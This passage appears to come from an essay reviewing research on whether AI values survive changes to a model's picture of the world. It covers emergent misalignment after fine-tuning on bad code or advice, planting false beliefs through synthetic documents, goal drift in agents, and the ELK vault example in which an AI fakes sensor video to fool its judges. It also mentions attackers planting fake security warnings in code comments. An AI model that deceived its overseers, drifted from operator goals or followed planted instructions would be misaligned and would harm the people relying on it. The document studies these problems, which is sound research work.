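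Clarke and colleagues produced a strong effect in small models by putting the name "Michael" in front of every request that had an outdated answer. They then mixed in requests from "James" and "Alice", answered with names from the same book that are still in use. After training, they asked the model ten general questions, including how men and women should divide labour, how nations should manage immigration and how many states the US has. Another language model judged whether each answer belonged to the nineteenth century.

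With training on only 600 outdated names, at most 10 percent of the answers to Michael did. Adding 20,000 current names raised the rate to 71.9 percent in Qwen3-8B and 77.3 percent in Gemma-3-4b-it, a small Google model. For James and Alice it never exceeded 6.1 percent. Longer training doesn't explain the rise, because Gemma reached only 7.7 percent after equally long training with 100 outdated names.

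Clarke and colleagues suggest that the modern names work by contrast. If every example contains both a bird question and Michael, training can't separate their effects. The contrast was strongest when James and Alice got the modern names of the same birds that Michael got old names for. In training sets of 5,000 examples, this raised Gemma's rate from 32.0 to 74.3 percent. Using general instructions instead of bird names had almost no effect. The models therefore seem to have responded to the age of the names and connected it with much else typical of the period.

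It is less clear how much their values changed. Some of the ten questions are about opinions and others about facts, and the published rates combine them, so a model could score highly even if its factual answers changed more than its opinions. The judge was also lenient. A person who checked 220 of Gemma's answers that the judge had counted found a coherent persona in only 55.5 percent, and many of the rest contained just a few archaic or historical fragments. On a sample of 40, a stricter rater found a coherent persona in 27.5 percent. But the fragments also appeared only in answers to Michael, so the training clearly affected answers on subjects well beyond birds.

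A gradualist could call this co-adaptation, since opinions from the 1830s fit a picture of the world from the 1830s, though the training data contained no opinions. The model's original outlook also remained available, because a user called James got ordinary answers from the same weights. The model resembles the physics student who keeps an everyday ontology for everyday use, except that which outlook it uses depends on the user's first name. We can't tell from the answers whether the model had adopted a false belief about the date or was playing a part.

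### Insecure code and broad harm

Earlier in 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o, another OpenAI model, on 6,000 requests for Python code, paired with answers containing security flaws that the requests had not asked for. Afterwards the model gave malicious advice on unrelated subjects and expressed a willingness to harm people, which the team called emergent misalignment. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (Schreiber and Goldstein, 2026) reports that the original misalignment rate was 20 percent on eight questions that Betley's team had picked because the answers were interesting, and 6 percent on 48 questions fixed in advance.

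According to *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025), the effect was most pronounced in GPT-4o and Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct. It did not arise after training on secure code, or on insecure code that the data presented as educational. The educational control is more informative because it shows that flawed code alone isn't enough to change a model's other behaviour. It suggests that the change depends on what the code implies about its writer. A person who slips flawed code to a customer probably means harm, unlike someone who supplies it to a class, who is probably a teacher.

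Schreiber and Goldstein repeated the experiment with GPT-4o and 12 open models. They trained two copies of each, one on insecure and one on secure code, and compared how the copies completed 240 sentences. One sentence began with a person whose trust someone had betrayed. In the completions from DeepSeek-V3.1, a large Chinese model, the person ended the friendship after the model was trained on secure code, and went after the traitor with a gun after it was trained on insecure code. GPT-4o showed the effect again. Of the 12 open models, only DeepSeek-V3.1 and Qwen3-235B, which were among the largest, showed it in both training runs. Three more showed it in one run of two. Most models' values therefore survived this training, as far as the test could detect, but the link with size counts against expecting stronger models to be more stable.

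The timing of the change also fits poorly with the gradualist view. In one run, DeepSeek-V3.1 had learned 93 percent of the coding task by step 8 of 40 with no significant misalignment, but its alignment then fell sharply. As with grokking, no one could have predicted the change from the score on the training task. In five of the seven runs with misalignment, stopping early would have avoided it and still kept at least 90 percent of what the model had learned about the task.

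Lowering the learning rate also helped. At 3 percent of the default rate, GPT-4o retained 97.7 percent of its performance on the task while its misalignment fell by 76.5 percent. But a lower rate on the same data also moves the weights less in total, so this result doesn't clearly support the premise about small steps. To isolate the effect of step size, researchers would have to continue training with the smaller steps until the weights had moved as far as they did at the default rate.

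Researchers disagree about whether the onset is abrupt. Edward Turner and colleagues (2025) reported a sharp transition during such training, visible as a sudden turn in the path of the LoRA weights. *An Emergent Mirage* trained Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct on alternating rounds of risky and safe financial advice and found no reproducible jump. A turn appeared around step 200 of the first round but not in later rounds.

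### The toxic persona

Training on code changed values that have nothing to do with code, so the two must share something inside the model. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI looked for it in GPT-4o in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025). They first tested whether training in other fields had the same effect. They wrote 6,000 questions in each of eight fields, including health, law and car maintenance, and fine-tuned the model on wrong answers. Wrong answers in every field produced broad misalignment, and correct answers did not. For example, a model trained on bad advice about cars suggested robbing a bank to a user who needed money.

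The researchers compared the model before and after fine-tuning using a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that breaks activations down into a few active directions from a very large set. It had learned 2.1 million directions from text of the kind GPT-4o was originally trained on. The researchers picked the 1,000 directions whose activity had risen most on their test questions and steered the model with each. Ten of these had strong effects, making the original GPT-4o misaligned when added and reducing misalignment in the fine-tuned models when subtracted.

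The strongest of the ten, which Wang and colleagues named the toxic persona, was most active on quotations from morally dubious characters. Several others concerned sarcasm or satirical bad advice. In the researchers' account, the model learns many characters from its original training text, because knowing who is speaking helps it predict what comes next. Fine-tuning on bad advice strengthens the characters who would give it, since this lowers the loss. These characters also lie, threaten and break the law, so the model starts to do the same.

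*Follow the Gradient* (2026) describes later work which found that different misaligned models converge on a similar direction for general misalignment. That work argued that this broad solution reaches a lower loss and is more stable than a narrow one, which could explain why training a model to write bad code strengthens a whole character instead of teaching only that task. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) found that a model's activations before narrow fine-tuning could predict how aligned its answers to particular questions would be afterwards. How a model's values change therefore depends heavily on the associations it already has.

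A rival explanation is that fine-tuning weakens the good behaviour instilled by earlier safety training. Schreiber and Goldstein found some support for this, since models that began better aligned lost more alignment. But Wang and colleagues found about as much misalignment in a version of GPT-4o that had never had safety training, which suggests that the loss of safety training can't fully explain the effect. They also produced misalignment in o3-mini, a reasoning model, by rewarding wrong answers. A reward contains far less information than a written answer, so most of the broader behaviour must have come from what the model had already learned.

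The same mechanism can operate without any harmful data. *Aligned Data Can Induce Misalignment via Context Confusion* (2026) measured the average shift that fine-tuning causes in a model's internal representation of the training requests. Adding this shift to the original model's activations on other questions produced significantly more misaligned answers than adding a random vector.

### How far a change spreads

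Some of these changes are less obviously evil. *Innocuous-Seeming Data, Latent Ideology* (2026) describes versions of GPT-4.1 fine-tuned only on economics, with either a right-wing or a left-wing slant. When asked an open question about Black people, one right-leaning version attributed remaining disparities mainly to skills and preferences rather than discrimination. The researchers selected this answer as an extreme example, but it is closer than bank robbery to what people usually mean by a change of values.

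The spread follows a pattern. Mukherjee, Goel and colleagues (2026), in *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?*, trained five models on unsafe or sycophantic answers in one field and measured the same trait in others. If $p_{\text{in}}$ is the rate of such answers in the training field and $p_{\text{out}}$ the rate in another, then approximately

$$\Phi^{-1}(p_{\text{out}}) = \alpha + \beta\, \Phi^{-1}(p_{\text{in}}),$$

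where $\Phi^{-1}$ converts a rate into standard deviations on a normal curve, so that 50 percent becomes 0 and 84 percent becomes 1. For a given pair of fields, different models fell on roughly the same line. Changing the learning rate or weight decay mostly moved a model along the line, which means that it reduced the spread only by weakening what the model learned in the training field.

The slope sometimes depended on which layers the researchers trained. For the step from medical to do-it-yourself advice, $\beta$ was 0.63 when they trained only the first three layers and 0.37 when they trained only the last three. Suppose that 10 percent of the do-it-yourself answers are unsafe when half of the medical ones are. If the medical rate rises to 84 percent, the do-it-yourself rate rises to about 26 percent with the first slope and 18 percent with the second. A larger slope for early layers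 is expected if representations are shared, because a change in an early layer alters features that all later layers use. But sycophancy spread almost completely whichever layers they trained, so choosing layers by depth isn't a general way to control spread.

People are poor at predicting how the effects of training will spread. In *Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects*, Ye, Steinhardt and colleagues (2026) showed machine-learning researchers samples of training data and asked which behaviour the data would cause. The researchers were right 63 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for random guessing. A leading language model was right 86 percent of the time on the same 64 datasets. Ye and colleagues had searched for data with surprising effects, so ordinary data may be easier to judge. But they also cite a case where Anthropic trained Claude Opus 4.7 on a dataset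 of business skills and found after release that it had made the model more dishonest.

### Directions that survive further training

Other studies find that value-related directions persist through further training. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) extracted vectors for four traits from early pretraining checkpoints of OLMo-3-7B, an open model. The same vectors also steered the finished assistant, after later training had shaped its manners and refusals. The paper concludes that this later training adjusts how strongly a model expresses a persona rather than building the persona anew.

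*Fail-Closed Alignment for Large Language Models* (2026) found something similar for refusal. Its training method produces several directions that make a model decline harmful requests. In each of three final models, seven or eight of these directions were still more active on harmful requests than on harmless ones, and four to six of them, when added individually, made the model refuse many harmless requests. The method may favour directions that persist, so the result shows only that directions can persist.

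A direction can stay stable through fine-tuning without the model's values staying stable too. In the small conservation network, the direction of the bird feature changed and the value head failed to follow. In GPT-4o, by contrast, a set of directions learned from ordinary text still described the model well after fine-tuning, but the toxic persona became more active. Stable directions make a model easier to monitor, but they also make it easy for a few thousand examples of bad code to strengthen a whole persona. Nobody has established the limits of this stability, and *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist* (2026) leaves open whether persona vectors survive fine-tuning.

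Fine-tuning on old texts does not always give a model an old picture of the world. *Domain Adaptation and Reasoning Frameworks in Language Models* (2026) fine-tuned a language model of only 110 million parameters on astronomy texts that put the Earth at the centre of the universe. The share of the model's statements that put the Earth there fell from 3.3 to 1.9 percent, and the researchers concluded that training had mainly changed its style. The large difference in model size may explain why whole treatises had less effect than a list of birds, since a model this small may have no coherent outlook to switch to.

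### Inserting a false belief

Fine-tuning on bird names or bad code changes a model's beliefs only by implication, if at all. A more direct test of the gradualist reply would change one belief and check whether the model's values change too. Researchers already have a method for changing a belief, called synthetic document fine-tuning. A language model writes thousands of articles, textbook passages and similar texts that treat a false claim as true, and another model trains on them as if they were ordinary text.

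In *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025), researchers fine-tuned models on 40,000 documents per topic, each about 500 tokens long. One set gave false tips for baking cakes, and another falsely reported that Kansas voters had accepted an abortion ban. The training left readable traces in the models' activations, and these shrank when the researchers used fewer documents or mixed in unrelated text. *Believe It or Not* (2025) found that beliefs took hold better when the documents agreed with one another and stated the claim directly. Realism mattered much less, and credible sources made no difference.

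Fine-tuning doesn't always make a model believe a new fact. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) notes that it may fail for implausible claims in particular, and that a model may only be acting as if it believes the claim. When fine-tuning does work, the belief is fairly robust. *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (2026) trained 25 models on one false fact each, with 10,000 documents per fact, and these models withstood a user's objections better than models that were only given the fact in a prompt.

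These measurements assess a model's beliefs by comparing its answers with the true and false versions of a claim. They do not show whether its values changed, and neither would a change in its recommendations. One of the inserted claims, for example, concerned the approval of Relyvrio, a drug for the nerve disease ALS. A model that wrongly believes a drug is approved may recommend it more often even if its concern for patients has not changed.

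To detect a change in values, researchers would have to hold the relevant facts fixed. They could ask about an imaginary drug, include all the evidence in the question, and see whether the model weighs safety differently than it did before training. They would also need to train a second model on equally many documents in the same style but with true content, since the bird names show that style alone can change a model's outlook. If the model had clearly adopted a new belief and its values stayed the same, that would be better evidence for the gradualist than any surviving direction.

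### What the premises gain and lose

The toxic persona feature supports the premise that values and world model share representations. GPT-4o acquired the feature while learning to predict text, where it helped predict the lines of unpleasant characters, and after fine-tuning it shaped the advice the model gave to users. But the gradualist also expected this sharing to make values keep pace as knowledge improves. GPT-4o's values changed without the model learning anything new about whether people deserve harm. They changed because the fine-tuning data fitted a certain sort of author, and they would presumably have changed just as readily if the data had fitted a virtuous one.

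The fine-tuning in these experiments included no correction, because the loss covered only the training task. In the terms of the small network, $k$ was zero for every value the task did not touch. When Wang and colleagues added correction, it seemed to need very few examples. About 120 examples of secure code almost eliminated the misalignment that 6,000 insecure ones had caused, and correct health advice did nearly as well. *An Emergent Mirage* gives some reason for caution. Its models also recovered after about 40 safe examples, but this rapid recovery largely disappeared once the researchers made the safe answers as short as the risky ones.

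Even when a problem is easy to correct, someone has to notice it first. When only 5 percent of the training data was bad, the toxic persona feature in GPT-4o was already more active, but the misalignment score was still zero. Monitoring that feature would have given a warning, but Wang and colleagues knew to watch it because they had already seen the misalignment it caused. Anyone who tested the bird-name models only as James or Alice would have found little wrong with them.

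## Language models that revise their picture of the world in context

A user can give a model a new picture of its circumstances just by typing, without changing its weights as fine-tuning does. A model's context window holds all the text it can take into account at once, including its instructions, the conversation so far and any documents or search results. For each new token, a mechanism called attention combines information from the tokens before it. The activations for "Mercury" therefore differ between texts about planets and texts about thermometers, even though the weights are the same.

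Reasoning models add to their own context by writing out intermediate steps before they answer. Each step can build on the last, so a model may reach a conclusion that nobody gave it. Agents, which are models that use tools to act over many steps, often also keep notes and read them in later sessions.

None of this involves a gradient, so $k = 0$ in the terms of the small conservation network, and the gradualist argument doesn't apply in its original form. But a frozen model has one advantage over a network that keeps training without correction, because its changes last only as long as the text that caused them, and deleting the conversation restores the original model.

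### Familiar words on an artificial grid

In *ICLR* (here short for "in-context learning of representations"), Park, Lee and colleagues (2025) tested whether context alone can give familiar words new relations to each other. They placed common words such as "apple", "bird" and "sand" at random on a grid, four by four in the main example. A program then moved at random from neighbour to neighbour and listed the words it passed. Llama-3.1-8B, a fairly small model from Meta, saw only this list and had to predict the next word. Its score was the total probability it gave to the current word's neighbours.

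The lists were 1,400 tokens long. A later reproduction, *In-context learning of representations can be explained by induction circuits*, reports a score of about 0.90 after roughly 1,000 tokens. Park and colleagues found that the score rose slowly at first and then suddenly much faster, and that larger grids needed more context before the faster rise began.

The model's activations changed too. To measure this, the researchers averaged the recent activations for each word $i$ into a vector $h_i$ and calculated

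$$E = \sum_{i,j} A_{ij}\, \lVert h_i - h_j \rVert^2,$$

where $A_{ij}$ is 1 if words $i$ and $j$ are neighbours on the grid and 0 if they aren't. A low $E$ means that neighbours have similar representations. It reached its minimum shortly before the score began to climb quickly. By then, a plot of the word vectors along the two directions in which they varied most looked like a slightly crooked grid.

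The old meanings remained when the researchers arranged the days of the week on a ring in a shuffled order. The two main directions in the model's representations still showed the ordinary week, and the new ring appeared only in the third and fourth. Even so, with enough context, the model predicted the days in their new order. This fits the shard-theory comment's idea that a new ontology joins the old one instead of replacing it.

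Whether the model had learned a map is less clear. *In-context learning of representations can be explained by induction circuits* points out that a simple rule solves the task: if "bird" followed "apple" earlier, predict "bird" the next time "apple" appears. Some attention heads, which are small units within a language model's attention mechanism, carry out this rule. Switching off the 32 heads most involved in this recall lowered the score from about 0.90 to 0.40 but left the grid pattern intact. Switching off 32 heads that copy information from the previous word lowered the score to about 0.30 and broke up the pattern. Switching off 32 random heads made little difference.

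The grid may therefore be a by-product of copying from the previous word. In a walk between neighbours, this copying mixes each word's representation with those of its neighbours, and doing this once to 16 random vectors is enough to produce a grid. But the copying starts at once, so it doesn't explain why the pattern appears only late in the text. Park and colleagues had some evidence that the pattern affects predictions. When they moved a word's activations to another word's place along the two main directions, the model's top prediction was a neighbour of that other word 57 percent of the time, compared with 17 percent when they changed nothing.

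For values, it matters most whether a model can use a new concept for something other than the task that produced it. In *Language Models Struggle to Use Representations Learned In-Context*, Lepori, Linzen and colleagues (2026) showed models the same kind of walk, then a few examples of a rule, such as naming the word two rows down, and asked them to apply the rule to a new case. Four open models of up to 27 billion parameters did poorly, reaching only about 40 percent accuracy even on the four-by-four grid. When the prompt listed every word's coordinates, some exceeded 75 percent, so the rule itself was not the main obstacle. Leading reasoning models did somewhat better without the coordinates but were still unreliable.

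A frozen model can thus represent a distinction that its other computations hardly use. Suppose the conservation system reads months of sensor logs, and its activations come to separate live birds from loudspeakers. Its recommendations might still treat the two alike, and no later update would correct this. But the listed coordinates helped a great deal, which suggests that a model is more likely to act on the difference if it writes "some of these birds are recordings" in its reasoning.

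### Facts that flip during a conversation

In *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation* (2026), Lampinen, Li and colleagues looked in the activations of Gemma 3 27B, an open Google model, for a direction that separates true answers from false ones. They gave the model yes-or-no questions with each possible answer filled in and fitted a classifier to the activations at that answer. Then they repeated the measurement at different points in a conversation.

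Telling the model that it was "opposite day" and giving it a couple of examples was enough to reverse the factuality direction. A direction fitted to ethical questions also reversed. This is weak evidence that the model's values changed, because both directions may have tracked which answer the user expected. Lampinen and colleagues recognized this problem, and in their later experiments they used a factuality direction fitted to opposite-day examples as well.

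Even this sturdier direction reversed on particular topics. The researchers replayed two conversations to Gemma as though it had taken part in them. In one, a model discusses its own consciousness. In the other, it praises the spiritual power of chakras and ends up describing itself as a god. The table gives the percentage of questions that Gemma answered correctly by the researchers' key:

| Questions about | No conversation | After consciousness | After chakras |
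|---|---|---|---|
| General facts | 99.0 | 95.0 | 95.0 |
| The model's identity | 90.0 | 86.7 | 63.3 |
| Consciousness | 86.4 | 36.4 | – |
| Chakras | 77.8 | – | 0 |

Lampinen and colleagues think role-play is the more likely explanation for these results. Distraction can't explain them, since the model's knowledge of general science was intact. In a script where two copies of a model argued about whether they were conscious, the representation flipped whenever the speaker changed. A science-fiction story about a civilization inside the sun hardly changed it. After the chakra conversation, a single exchange in which the model criticized its earlier answers moved the representation part of the way back. The representation would probably not reverse so easily if the model's beliefs had changed.

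Role-play can still do harm, because a user who asks about chakras gets the wrong answer whether or not the model is role-playing. The effect was stronger in the models with 12 and 27 billion parameters than in the one with 4 billion, so size offers no obvious protection. The effect also makes monitoring harder, because steering Gemma along the same direction pushed it towards "yes" in an empty context but towards "no" after the chakra conversation. Anyone monitoring a feature like the toxic persona would need to check that it keeps its meaning over a long conversation. However, the study covers only a handful of conversations, and it doesn't establish that the factuality direction causes the model's answers.

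### Debates and long books

Geng, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models*, asked models the same questions before and after various activities. In one activity, two models debated moral dilemmas and requests that one model had accepted and the other had refused. Afterwards, GPT-5 had changed 54.7 percent of its stated positions and Claude Sonnet 4 had changed 24.9 percent. GPT-5 changed 72.7 percent when the other model was instructed to persuade it with relevant facts.

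Reading had smaller effects. After reading political works of up to 80,000 words, Grok 4 changed 27.2 percent of its answers to survey questions on subjects such as gun control, and GPT-5 changed 13.5 percent. The models also did tasks in which their choice of tool implied a position. After debates, Claude Sonnet 4 changed 40.0 percent of these choices, considerably more than the share of its stated positions that changed. In GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4, stated positions shifted within the first few rounds of persuasion, while tool choices kept shifting as the conversation went on.

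The debates measure how a model responds to pressure, though some of the arguments may have been good enough to make changing position reasonable. The changes after reading look more like the result of a revised picture of the world, but a further test makes this doubtful. In a test with six of the texts and ten questions, Geng and colleagues blanked out the sentences most similar in meaning to each question. Even with 200 sentences removed, Grok 4 changed its answer in 90 percent of cases after reading conservative texts. The general outlook of a book seems to have mattered more than what it said about the issue, much as a list of old bird names could bring out nineteenth-century opinions. However, the method may have missed relevant sentences, because a passage can be relevant to gun control without resembling a question about it.

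Researchers would need to vary the evidence and the social setting separately to show that a model had changed its picture of the world. They could present the same facts in a neutral report, in a heated argument and in an openly fictional story. If the model has learned from the facts, its answers should change about as much after the report as after the argument, and much less after the story. It should also apply the facts to decisions that none of the texts mention. If it returns to its old answers as soon as the other speaker leaves, pressure or role-play is the better explanation.

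### Long-running agents that lose their goal

Goal drift is an agent's tendency to depart from the goal it was given. *Technical Report* (2025), by Arike and colleagues, tested for it with a simulated investment fund. For example, the system prompt (the operator's standing instructions) sets the goal of maximizing profit, while news and messages from stakeholders push the agent to reduce emissions. All the agents tended to drift more when the task was long and the pressure was strong, partly because they increasingly copied patterns from earlier in the context.

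Newer models drift much less under this pressure. In *Inherited Goal Drift*, Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026) ran the test for 30 steps and scored each agent from 0 to 1. If an agent invests its whole budget, the score is the share of money in the wrong kind of stock. GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024, drifted, but GPT-5.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash and the other newer models stayed at zero apart from small fluctuations.

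The researchers then let GPT-4o-mini drift for 30 steps, gave another model the whole record in its context, and had it take over. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Gemini 2.5 Flash continued in the wrong direction. The reasoning versions of Gemini and Claude usually identified the right goal but had trouble carrying it out. Only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini consistently pursued the right goal. All these models date from 2025 or earlier, so stronger agents may do better.

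Another experiment produced something closer to value lag. Agents had to reduce emissions until they reached a threshold and then switch to maximizing profit. Newer models took over from GPT-4o-mini ten steps after a long first phase. Most knew that profit was now the goal and put new money into profitable stocks, but they kept the environmental stocks already in the portfolio, even though the instructions covered the entire budget. Only GPT-5.1 consistently reached a score of zero within ten steps.

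None of these agents had to revise a concept. "Profit" and "emissions" meant the same throughout, and only the amount of pressure or the example set by earlier trades changed. The tests therefore provide little evidence about an ontological crisis, but they show how easily a frozen model's behaviour can depart from a goal that it can still state.

Values from training may hold better than goals from a prompt. *Asymmetric Goal Drift in Coding Agents Under Value Conflict* (2026) reports that coding agents readily broke instructions that conflicted with security or privacy, but resisted drifting away from those values. Violations tended to increase as context built up. An operator might object, especially since an attacker could invent a security problem in a code comment to make an agent ignore its instructions. For the gradualist, though, it is a good sign that a long context often pushed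 agents towards values they had learned in training.

Some long runs fail in ways that have little to do with the model's goals, and it would be a mistake to treat these failures as a new set of values. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of research on long-running agents, discusses Vending-Bench, in which a model runs a simulated vending-machine business for more than 20 million tokens. Capable models made a profit in most runs, but every model had some runs in which it fell into a loop of bizarre behaviour and rarely recovered. These breakdowns had no clear connection to how full the model's context window was.

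### Learning to learn

Gradualists can answer that the relevant gradient updates happened earlier. A language model trains on an enormous variety of texts, and many of them introduce a new term, overturn an assumption or reveal that the narrator was wrong. Later training adds long tasks in which the agent's first picture of the situation turns out to be mistaken, and rewards it for finishing properly anyway. Training thus shapes a procedure for evaluating things in the light of whatever the context contains. If $c$ stands for a context and $D$ for the range of contexts used in training, the weights change so as to reduce

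$$\mathbb{E}_{c \sim D}\,[\,L(\theta; c)\,],$$

the average loss over all of them. In the small network, this would be like replacing the fixed direction $h$ with a direction $h(c)$ that the network works out afresh for each context. Then $k$ can be zero while the head still turns with the feature, because the frozen weights contain a rule for turning it.

This was Demski's reason for doubting that Byrnes's agent would have to keep learning after deployment. He said GPT-3 had led people in the field to conclude that the best route to such learning is to train on a huge and varied dataset beforehand, and that the ability to learn from context then develops on its own. He thought this would provide much of what Byrnes wanted from online learning, and that memory networks could provide long-term storage. He called the result mesa-learning, meaning a learning process that arises inside a network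 trained by another learning process.

Byrnes wanted online updates partly so that an agent could refer back to an idea from a conversation for as long as it operates, and partly so that it could learn when a new idea is useful. Demski found the second reason more interesting, but thought new architectures might handle that learning without changing the weights.

Demski's view has held up well as a prediction about what developers would build, since most deployed language models have frozen weights and many agents rely on notes. But he was disputing whether online updates are necessary, and that doesn't show that values learned beforehand will carry over to new concepts. Byrnes's argument applies most strongly to ideas unlike anything in the training data. An agent that still receives reward can find out that it has misjudged such an idea, but a frozen one has only its learned procedure to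 go by. If that procedure is wrong, more thinking may repeat the mistake.

The experiments partly support the learning-to-learn answer. GPT-5.1 kept its goal under pressure and after a bad handover, with no updates to its weights, and Gemma kept its general knowledge through conversations that reversed its answers on chakras. But the models that Lepori and colleagues tested had trouble using even a new grid of 16 words, which is far simpler than a new theory of what a person is.

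### What the training would have to cover

Suppose that contexts in training turn the bird feature by up to 30 degrees, and that the head learns to follow it exactly. After deployment, a context turns the feature by 50 degrees. If the learned rule extends to larger turns, the lag is zero. If the rule stops at 30 degrees, the lag is 20 degrees, as large as the error that judges in the car park caused. Both rules have the same loss on every training context, so the outcome depends on how the network happens to generalize.

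Varied training contexts therefore help only if they change the concepts the values depend on, and most conversations don't change the concepts of "person" and "harm". As with corrective feedback, the contexts must also include cases where the old and new concepts lead to different actions. A thousand stories about mistaken identity would do little to help the conservation system if none of them made it choose between a bird and a recording.

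Training must also include contexts that should not change the model's picture of the world, such as flattery, fiction and repetition. Otherwise the model could learn to adopt whatever picture it saw most recently. But too many examples of this kind could make it resist changes it should make. Menon and colleagues had agents pursue profit for 15 steps and then rewrote the system prompt to make lower emissions the goal. The standard version of Claude Sonnet 4.5, which had resisted pressure in the first experiment, consistently failed to adopt the new goal, while the reasoning version usually adopted it. The persistence that looked like a stable value in the first experiment therefore looks like value lag in this one. Strict obedience to the system prompt doesn't resolve this. In a direct test, Qwen3-235B followed the system prompt over a conflicting user more reliably than any other model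 outside the GPT-5 family, yet it readily inherited drift.

### When memory outgrows training

Length is the hardest condition to meet. Developers can train on tasks that last hours or days, but an agent with stored notes may work for years. At some point its memory will contain combinations of facts and concepts unlike those in any training context. The memory will also be too large to read at once, so the agent will have to work from summaries or retrieve a few notes at a time.

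Summaries lose detail. *Governing Evolving Memory in LLM Agents* (2026) describes how repeated summarizing can gradually change what a memory says, including how strongly a user prefers something. Suppose the conservation agent's notes say that recordings don't count as birds, and this remark has a 95 percent chance of surviving each summary. After 20 summaries, the chance that it remains is about 36 percent. *The Horizon Gap* lists such compression as a cause of goal drift, because it can erase parts of the context without anyone noticing.

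Keeping the remark doesn't guarantee that the agent will use it. *Can Agent Memory Systems Track Evolving State?* (2026) studies cases in which an agent acts on an outdated fact even though the correction is in its context. These cases are hard to identify, and a judge model from another company agreed only moderately with the original labels. *The LLM Proposes, the Executive Disposes* (2026) distinguishes two ways an agent can lose a goal. In commitment drift, the goal is missing from later contexts, so reminding the agent should help. In binding drift, the context contains both the goal and the things it is about, but the agent loses the connection between them. For example, an agent could still know it should protect birds and have the loudspeakers in its notes, but fail to connect the two. Repeating "protect birds" might not help in that case.

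Memory also weakens an advantage of frozen weights, which is that deleting a conversation restores the original model. If the agent has written its conclusions into its notes, they survive the deletion. Later sessions start from those conclusions, perhaps without the evidence that led to them, and may build on them. The operator could erase the notes, but would then lose what the agent has learned.

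Developers can try to replace the missing gradient with supervision during the run. *Learning to Steer LLM Agents and Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) uses reinforcement learning to train a separate steering agent to detect and correct goal drift while the main agent works. A check at the end can come too late, and drift often consists of steps that each look plausible. This supervision amounts to a new source of $k$, applied to the agent's context instead of its weights. But the steering agent also needs a concept of the goal. If it keeps the old concept, it may treat a justified revision as drift and undo it. If it reads the same notes and adopts the new concept, it may not correct the main agent for protecting loudspeakers.

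## Feedback from judges who know less than the system

People who rate the conservation system's plans are in much the same position as that steering agent. Their feedback can keep the system's values directed at live birds only if they can still tell good outcomes from bad ones after the system starts using concepts they lack.

Judges don't always need the system's concepts to evaluate its results. A patient can tell that a drug has stopped the pain without knowing any pharmacology, and someone who walks through the forest will notice that the song comes from loudspeakers. Ignorance matters more when the judges can't see the result, when the result comes too late to affect training, or when only someone with the missing concept would notice a problem.

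### A diamond in a guarded vault

*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021), a report from the Alignment Research Center (ARC), studies this problem with an imaginary AI that guards a diamond in a vault full of sensors and machinery. The AI's predictor takes the video from a camera so far and a possible sequence of actions, and predicts what the camera will show next. People rate some of the predicted videos, another model learns to predict their ratings, and the AI searches for the actions whose predicted video should get the best rating. Many action sequences are too complicated for people to follow, so they can judge them only by the video. The search may therefore pick a sequence that swaps the diamond for a fake or feeds the camera a false picture.

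To predict that video correctly, the predictor had to compute what would happen to the camera. The system therefore has, in some sense, information about the tampering, which the designers would like to extract. They could add a reporter, a second output head that uses the predictor's internal computations to answer questions such as "Is the diamond in the vault?" They would train it on situations simple enough for people to be sure of the answer, and hope that it also answered honestly in harder ones.

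Christiano and colleagues describe two reporters that this training could produce. The direct translator converts the AI's picture of the world into human terms. If the AI represents what is at every point in space, the translator locates the diamond and reports whether it is inside the vault. De Blanc's map $\phi$ was meant to do the same thing. *ARC's first technical report*, the Alignment Research Center's announcement of the work, describes learning such a mapping as the core difficulty. The human simulator instead works out what a person who saw the video and the actions would believe, and reports that.

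This table shows how each would answer the question about the diamond:

| Case | Direct translator | Human simulator | Judges' label |
|---|---|---|---|
| The vault stops a thief at the door | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| A thief carries the diamond out in full view | No | No | No |
| A thief takes it behind a crude photograph of the room | No | No | No |
| A thief takes it after faking the video without a trace | No | Yes | Yes |

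Both reporters earn full reward in the first three cases, and a million more cases like these would still reward them equally. In the fourth case their rewards differ, but the judges reward the wrong one. If the designers leave such cases out because nobody can label them reliably, both reporters still earn the same reward.

The same choice arises for values. Like Turner's robot, a system might come to value either diamonds or whatever people take to be diamonds, and both values would earn the same reward as long as the judges are right about every case they see.

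ARC doesn't claim that training would produce the human simulator. Christiano and colleagues wanted a method that works in the worst case, so they rejected any method if they could describe a plausible way for it to fail. They thought it plausible that training would produce an honest reporter, since the predictor already has the relevant knowledge. A gradualist can therefore accept the whole table and still expect training to find the direct translator.

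### Better-informed judges

One possible remedy is to use labels from someone who knows more than the observer. Christiano and colleagues considered having one person operate the vault, try to fool an observer, and then label the result. Suppose the camera software has a hundred weaknesses. The operator exploits one, and the observer checks three others and notices nothing. A reporter that simulated this observer would now lose reward, but it could earn full reward again by simulating a more thorough person who checks all hundred. It would still miss an attack based on physics that no human understands.

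AI assistants could teach the judges more physics, but explaining a piece of knowledge may take far more computation than acquiring it. Christiano and colleagues suggest that a model that can explain why a protein folds as it does might take much more computation to train than one that only predicts how it folds. If so, the judges would still know less than the system, however good their teachers were.

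People might instead use automated search to find the model of the world that predicts best, and adopt it. But that model might contain nothing that corresponds to "diamond", so the judges could predict the video without being able to say whether the diamond was there. They would then face an ontological crisis themselves, because their new model couldn't express the question they wanted to answer.

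Other proposals change which reporter training favours when two earn the same reward. The human simulator must contain a model of how people reason, so a penalty on complexity might favour the direct translator. But the translator has to grow with the AI's picture of the world, while a model of a person stays roughly the same size. A penalty that favours the translator in a less advanced system could therefore favour the simulator in a more advanced one.

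The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* discusses another strategy, which uses pairs of worlds that look identical on camera, with the diamond safe in one and stolen in the other. The human simulator has to give the same answer in both, so designers could reward reporters whose answers differ. But a reporter could also earn that reward by varying its answers with some hidden fact other than the diamond's location.

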